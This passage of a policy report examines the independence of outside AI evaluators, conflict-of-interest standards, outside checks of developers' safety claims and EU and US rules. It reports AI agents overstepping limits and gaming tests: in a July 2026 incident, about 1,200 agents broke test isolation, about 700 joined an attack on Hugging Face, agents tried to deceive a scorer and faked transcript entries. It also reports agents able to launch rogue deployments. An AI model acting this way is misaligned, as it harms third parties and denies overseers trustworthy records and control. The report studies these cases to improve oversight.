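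Its conditions on independence prohibit some ties and require the evaluator to disclose others. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company whose system is under evaluation) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes and staff who also work for the provider or a direct competitor.

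The checklist turns such conditions into questions for the evaluator. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Readers can then compare answers across evaluations without reading the contracts. But a "No" shows only that the evaluator believes it met that item as worded.

The forum cites as early adoption Transluce's evaluation of how models respond to people with mental health problems, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio's published principles. METR also answered the question about simultaneous employment in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Transluce and METR helped create the standard or the body behind it, so their use of it is weak evidence that other evaluators will accept it, and no evidence that developers will.

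### The open letter of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 initial signatories, later more than 200, included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of several evaluation organisations. They set five conditions:

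1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
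3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak promptly and directly to the company's board, and publish after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unwelcome report.
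5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

These conditions are more demanding than the control and conflict-of-interest clauses in AEF-1 because they also commit the developer. For example, Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment was broader than the third condition allows. But the exception for intellectual property is wide, and companies could use it to justify many of the redactions they already make. The signatories don't say who should decide whether an interest is "critical".

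The letter also permits developers to pay evaluators, as long as payment does not depend on the findings. Anthropic's payments to Faculty may therefore be compatible with the letter, although a large consultancy could struggle to show that it has no other significant business with frontier AI companies. The fourth condition matters because an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants another contract.

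Many of the signatories run organisations that would gain work or influence if companies accepted these terms. However, they say embedded evaluation should complement broader outside research and public transparency.

### Gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, thinks that even AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is far too lenient. His first post on the subject, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the forum's members have close ties to AI companies through staff and donors. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticises in his second post. He reports no other reply.

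Bak-Coleman's clearest criticism is about timing, and he is right about the wording. The checklist has a question on whether staff "simultaneously" work for the provider or a competitor, but that question does not cover someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract, or has a job offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent ties, and *PNAS* asks about the 48 months before submission.

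Section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, and a pending job offer is plainly relevant. An evaluator that concealed one would arguably violate AEF-1 even if it answered the employment question truthfully. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the METR evaluator's job talks, so METR appears to have disclosed more than the question required. The gap is more serious in the case of Cunningham, whose recent employment at OpenAI is missing from the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report*, according to Bak-Coleman. The general duty leaves the evaluator to decide whether a past job is relevant, and a specific question about employment in the past few years would remove that discretion.

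His criticism about competitors' stakes is also partly right. Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation, but not by its competitors. In principle, OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without violating that section, though section 2.4 would require disclosure of an equity stake. Such an evaluator might judge Anthropic too harshly.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but public announcements don't show whether it still holds the stake or has any control over the company. The September letter would partly close this gap because it says no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, but it doesn't specify whether a small shareholding counts as ownership.

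He also argues that AEF-1 says too little about family, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and then evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal this, though the general duty in section 2.4 might if the man considered his sister's shares relevant to his work.

Donors' holdings are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which fund the organisations that evaluate those companies. He argues that AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. The general duty could apply here too, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially when the money comes through a pooled fund.

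METR says it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. The rule covers the most direct conflict of interest, but its wording does not exclude outside investors who own shares in a developer.

Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to investors in oil companies funding the groups that inspect those companies. The comparison is useful, but donors often fund AI safety work because they think AI is dangerous, and they may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. A donor who holds shares in AI companies and also fears catastrophe could have mixed motives. This is a reason to disclose donors' major holdings, but not to assume that the money always favours the companies.

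METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a good general test, which Bak-Coleman quotes in criticizing METR. Staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how outsiders would react, when outsiders could decide for themselves if the details were published.

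His remaining criticism is that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current evaluation. Disclosure is a poor remedy, since nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back.

### Evidence from other kinds of auditing

Other industries have the same conflict. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. The case can't prove that the fees caused the failure, but it persuaded Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act made a committee of the company's board, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client.

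*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. These are correlations, and may arise because companies sponsor trials of products that are more likely to work. But they make it harder to assume that professional standards alone protect research from its funder's influence.

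The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories had to commission an environmental audit each year, and normally chose and paid the auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

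The researchers changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected more honest reports.

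This was a randomised experiment, so it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of sponsored and unsponsored studies. However, the researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Someone can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but experts may disagree about what an AI model's test results mean even when they have the same data. Repeat checks would therefore work better for a benchmark score than for a judgement that a model is safe.

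### How the remedies compare

Each of the main proposals deals with a different kind of influence:

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one developer's fees | The developer still picks the evaluator and controls access |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer's ability to choose a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one | Restrictions on access and publication |
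| Recusal periods | Recent employment and hopes of a job | The evaluator's dependence on the developer as an organisation |
| Publication rights | Developer's control over conclusions and wording | Fear of losing future access |

Pooled funding has the widest support, including from Anthropic. Developers, perhaps alongside governments, would pay into a common fund, and a third party would distribute the money. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would also accredit evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes as its model Germany's TÜV organisations, independent technical inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers.

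A pooled fund helps only if the developers don't control it. If they could threaten to stop contributing after a critical report, the fund would have the conflict of interest instead of the evaluator. Compulsory contributions would prevent this, but would require legislation.

Having a regulator assign evaluators comes closest to the experiment in Gujarat. Developers could not choose who evaluated them next, so evaluators would lose the incentive to be easy to work with. Licensing alone would not remove that incentive if developers could still choose among the licensed evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has promoted government licensing, told CNBC that evaluators dependent on the big AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff".

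Random assignment is also less practical for AI than for pollution. There are few expert evaluators, and an organisation that is good at testing biological knowledge may be bad at examining a training run. A regulator could instead choose from a list of organisations with the right skills, or let the developer reject one candidate without giving a reason. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Assigning unqualified evaluators might have that effect.

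An evaluator could bar staff from assessing a company where they had worked in the past two years or were seeking a job. Under a related rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm generally can't audit a client for a year if a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief. Recusal periods are easy to introduce, but in a small field a complete ban could exclude many of the people who understand frontier training best. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that American heart associations use for their medical guidelines. Experts with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain the developer's systems while others write the conclusions.

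Developers and evaluators could agree on publication rights now, without a new institution. A good contract would let the evaluator publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, set a deadline for redactions, and require the developer to explain each one. A third party with security clearance, which neither side could dismiss during the evaluation, could settle disputes over what is confidential. It could also say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, as STREAM allows for sensitive details in system cards.

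METR took no fee for its Anthropic assessment but could not publish much of its evidence, so such a contract would have helped readers more than a change in funding. It would have helped less with the report on the Hugging Face attack, where the researchers also worried that developers might not invite anyone in after the next incident. To address that worry, evaluators need a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

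## What outside checks have found

Despite these constraints, outside evaluators have seen enough non-public evidence to confirm some of the developers' claims and correct others. On some questions, they could not reach a conclusion or could not publish the evidence for one.

| Developer's position | Outside evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research is very low | METR | Unsettled, because METR found the argument inadequate |
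| OpenAI, July 2026: the agents in a hacking test work in isolation | METR and Redwood Research | Wrong, as about 1,200 agents communicated |
| Anthropic, August 2026: catastrophic risk from its mid-July models is low | METR | Confirmed |
| Anthropic, August 2026: research is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 | METR | Understated, as private figures implied 1.97 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: no sustained doubling attributable to AI | METR | Unsettled |
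| OpenAI, September 2026: Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases | UK AI Security Institute | True of OpenAI's test, but not of the institute's |

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR studied what the models could do, how well aligned they were, and how well the companies monitored them.

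METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge. This conclusion covers only minimal deployments, and starting a few unauthorised agents is presumably much easier than keeping them running once the company starts looking for them.

A reader could not have reached this conclusion from system cards, which mostly describe models on sale. But METR's summary covers the companies together, so readers can't use it to check any one company's safety statements, and a customer can't tell from it whether OpenAI monitors its agents better than Meta does. METR describes its own report as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

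Two months later, agents at OpenAI did something similar to what METR had described, but during a test rather than the company's ordinary work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

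OpenAI intended the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators call HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

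The isolation had failed before July. OpenAI later said in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

The test also didn't match the instructions given to the agents. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. The agents concluded that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check, and they put enormous effort into deceiving it, but the scorer made no such check. If the scorer accepted any correct code, an agent that cheated could have passed, so the benchmark's scores would have been unreliable even if no agent had attacked anyone.

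Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer. Locking up the answer key would therefore not remove the motive for a repeat, but removing the impossible tasks might. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 active on the message board while it was spreading joined in quickly.

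### What the investigators could check

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation of seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The three investigators eventually received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They couldn't run HPIM or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

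On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that read the message board but never joined the attack, so the sample couldn't reliably show how many agents joined. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

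If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have based their report on transcripts chosen by the company under investigation, about a fifth of those they eventually reviewed. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report.

They could test some of OpenAI's statements but not others:

| What OpenAI told the investigators | What they could establish |
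|---|---|
| The transcripts were unredacted | They noticed no signs of redaction |
| The main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on that system | This fitted what they saw, but they did not investigate it carefully |
| Reconstructing the time of each action was not feasible within the limits on time and computing | They built a reasonably reliable method for approximate times during their second visit |
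| HPIM was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell | They relied on OpenAI's statement |
| HPIM was unavailable to OpenAI's own researchers too | They relied on OpenAI's statement |

The agents had also tampered with the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain faked entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. A signed log would not solve this problem, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

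The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A different company's model would have been a better choice for this reason, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's unredacted transcripts to a competitor.

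### What the inquiry left open

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that some of the most important questions were out of scope. These included how the behaviour arose during training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation and planned remedies were. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, which is probably more comfortable for OpenAI than a finding about its training methods would have been.

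OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, citing intellectual property. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this.

According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts, so they know a good deal about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but much less about why OpenAI's training produced agents that would act this way.

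OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week. The outside investigators had not seen that report before publication, and checking it was out of scope. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covers the two accounts together, so a reader could easily assume that the investigators had confirmed OpenAI's. Axios also writes that thousands of agents collaborated on the message board, while the investigators count about 1,200 for the days they covered. Both figures could be right if the larger one is for a longer period.

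### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Anthropic's statements about how fast AI is accelerating its research have had more outside scrutiny than any other claim of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the company's report adequately supported this claim. The review left open how large the risk was, since a poorly supported claim can still be true. METR (2026) later updated the review and published both versions with an appendix on the differences. Readers of the Hugging Face report cannot compare drafts in this way.

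Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August revised the threshold for the automation of AI research, so the company's February and August judgements use different thresholds. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

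METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". This is a fair correction because "less than two", though accurate, could also have meant 1.3, so readers could not tell how close the company was to its threshold.

METR tentatively thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

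### How METR measured the pace

METR then made its own assessment. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, headcounts, computing data, staff surveys and internal analyses, and held about 15 interviews. According to METR's account, quoted by Zvi, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic occasionally withheld information it considered too sensitive.

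METR's figure of 1.9 compares how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The figure's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October, so its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is unlikely to have fully accounted for that model.

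The estimate depends on choices METR had to make. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that it fell because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration could be an error in the starting point.

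METR's overall conclusion is a judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team had some internal disagreements.

### Whether METR's finding contradicts the Opus 5.5 card

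Six weeks before METR published its figure of 1.9, Anthropic had denied any "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the Opus 5.5 card. The two look as if they conflict, or nearly do, but they measure different things. The card's claim is about a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose definition Zinner sets out:

| | METR's estimate | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
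| What doubles | Growth in scores on an index of benchmarks | The pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own rate before October 2025 | Both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress seen without it |
| Cause | Anything | AI must plausibly account for a substantial part |
| Future | Not included | The trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, and an expected doubling also counts |

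METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so on METR's figures AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72 times the old one. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 to 2.4. If "AI-attributable 2×" means AI must double the pace by itself, METR's central estimate supports the card, though not with much confidence.

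The policy requires only a doubling in which AI plausibly plays a substantial part, and 80% is surely substantial. On that reading, the comparison is between 1.9 and 2, and the measurement is far too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

A faster baseline, by contrast, would lower the figure. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If its fastest period without AI was, for example, 20% faster than the average METR used, the figure would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

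METR's finding shows that the card's short denial concealed how close the company was to the line, though it neither confirms nor refutes the card. Zvi says the card also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That figure gave readers a better idea of the company's position than the denial alone.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5 done in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September. METR may therefore be the unnamed external tester that Anthropic cited in the card. If so, the September testing and the November assessment are not two independent checks on Anthropic.

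### What Anthropic removed, and what it said next

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and METR's detailed description of the data it had seen. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's wish not to speed up other developers deserves some weight, since a guide to faster AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions cover the point that matters most for the threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers can examine the figure of 1.9, but they mostly have to trust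 METR on how much of it is due to AI. METR did disclose that it had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they account for how long it has lasted.

Anthropic's own statements then changed within days. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, in its card for Mythos 5.2, it called the judgement that the model had not met the threshold "uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the model had met it.

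The September card may still have been accurate when Anthropic published it. The company based the decision on its expectations of future models, which it could have revised after publishing the card. Outsiders can't assess that forecast because the filing doesn't name the models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR had seen such forecasts but could not publish them.

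ETV Bharat reported that on 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress at Anthropic and its position under its policy. A week later, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors had learned of the decision from an amended filing.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in 12% of runs when it seemed to have internet access by accident. The institute did not dispute OpenAI's result of 0%, but its test corrected the impression that figure had given.

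The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. A model with a 12% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing 24 independent cases in a row, so unless OpenAI's test was very small, the two tests were measuring different behaviour. The institute established this using only access to the model and a different scenario, without any internal documents.

In the United States, OpenAI itself published the account of CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent. It deserves credit for disclosing an unflattering result, but when a developer describes a government's tests, readers can't tell whether it has described all of them. An institute that publishes its own findings avoids this problem, but it still depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model unless it has a legal right to that access.

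### What the cases show together

Evaluators often changed their minds as they saw more. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information, so METR says it isn't confident in its current view. At OpenAI, the investigators rewrote their report after each return visit. Even an honest evaluator who has had a few days and a selection of documents may publish findings that they would have reversed after another week.

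The important corrections also came mostly from material the developer already had. Anthropic's private report contained doubts that the public version left out, and OpenAI had the transcripts showing how the agents had communicated. In these cases, the outsiders were useful more because they had different reasons for deciding what to tell the public than because they were better at testing models.

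The cases in the table at the start of this section are not a random sample, so they don't show that a third or a half of developers' safety claims are misleading. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission because anyone can download their weights.

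Selection could bias these findings in either direction. A developer has more reason to invite an evaluator when it expects a good result, which would make the industry look more careful than it is. But an attack on another company is hard to keep secret, and a developer may invite outsiders in because it already has a scandal to explain. The July inquiry probably shows OpenAI at its worst, and is weak evidence of how its tests usually go.

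Developers also influence which questions get an answer. METR wants the public to have evidence on whether models are misaligned, whether a developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating research. Its detailed study of acceleration covers only Anthropic, and the July investigation of misbehaving agents covers only OpenAI. No evaluator has published a comparable study of acceleration at OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether its research is accelerating as fast as Anthropic's.

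Some developers hardly appear in METR's reports. xAI has given METR access and free tokens, but it was not among the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, and none of the 15 model evaluations covers its models. A customer can therefore infer almost nothing about an xAI model's safety from the lack of a critical METR report.

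## What regulators and customers can require

Outside evaluators work with OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, so the companies can refuse any request for better access. A regulator with legal powers can demand evidence from an unwilling developer, and a customer can buy from another developer. As of early December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest powers to see frontier developers' test results. The US state laws rely mainly on what developers choose to publish.

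| Regime | Evidence the developer must produce | Who sees more than the public | Independent check | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Evaluation methods and results; under the Code, a report on each model | The Commission | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission |
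| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and a report with each model | The state, which receives summaries of risk from internal use | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The state | None required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Nothing that anyone can compel | Nobody by right | An outside auditor, by voluntary promise | None |
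| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | A framework, a report with each model, and an audit report | Auditors and the Commerce Department | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, keep a file of their evaluation methods, criteria and results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Customers and the public have no right to see this file. Companies that build one of these models into their own products get a separate set of documents about its abilities and limits, but these don't have to include evaluation results.

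The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a developer. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can ultimately order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

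The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for leaving something out of an answer, but it still has to know what to ask for. This rule doesn't cover a false statement in a public system card, because the card isn't an answer to the Commission.

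The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must show that it does in another way.

Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a confidential Model Report by the time it releases a model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report on time. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 explained this concretely.

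The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough for an official to see what kind of task the model faced and how it answered, but not to check a claim about rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.25% of tasks, five samples have about a 1% chance of including an example of the misbehaviour. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

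Signatories also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. A developer that finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty. The Code requires public summaries of the Model Report only when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European officials may know far more about a model than the people who use it.

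### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which they used third-party evaluators. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could meet the last requirement by saying so.

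About every three months, each large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The state does not routinely see the evaluation records behind these summaries. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted information for five years, so the state could subpoena it in a later investigation.

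SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might report "no significant uplift" after a study too small to detect a dangerous improvement. That statement could misinform readers, but the developer would probably not have broken the law if its staff sincerely and reasonably believed it.

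A developer may also have no duty to report an agent that escapes from a test and copies data from someone else's server, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

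New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will report to a new office in the state's financial regulator. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that, of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit. Its annual audits start in 2028, so until then none of the three laws will require developers to let an outsider check their claims.

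Two other California bills concern auditors and certifiers. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. The first version of SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence could persuade developers to accept outside scrutiny, but it would also reward them for finding a lenient certifier. Neither version would require developers to hand over their evaluation records.

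The state laws may not last in their current form. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported at the time that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. The companies can ignore the accord without penalty, but one that publicly claims to follow it and doesn't could be sued for deceiving the public, under the kind of general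 law California is now using against OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would replace developers' promises with legal duties. Under the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a developer counts as "large" if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay could not depend on its findings. It would have access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the developer could require it to work on site and restrict its note-taking.

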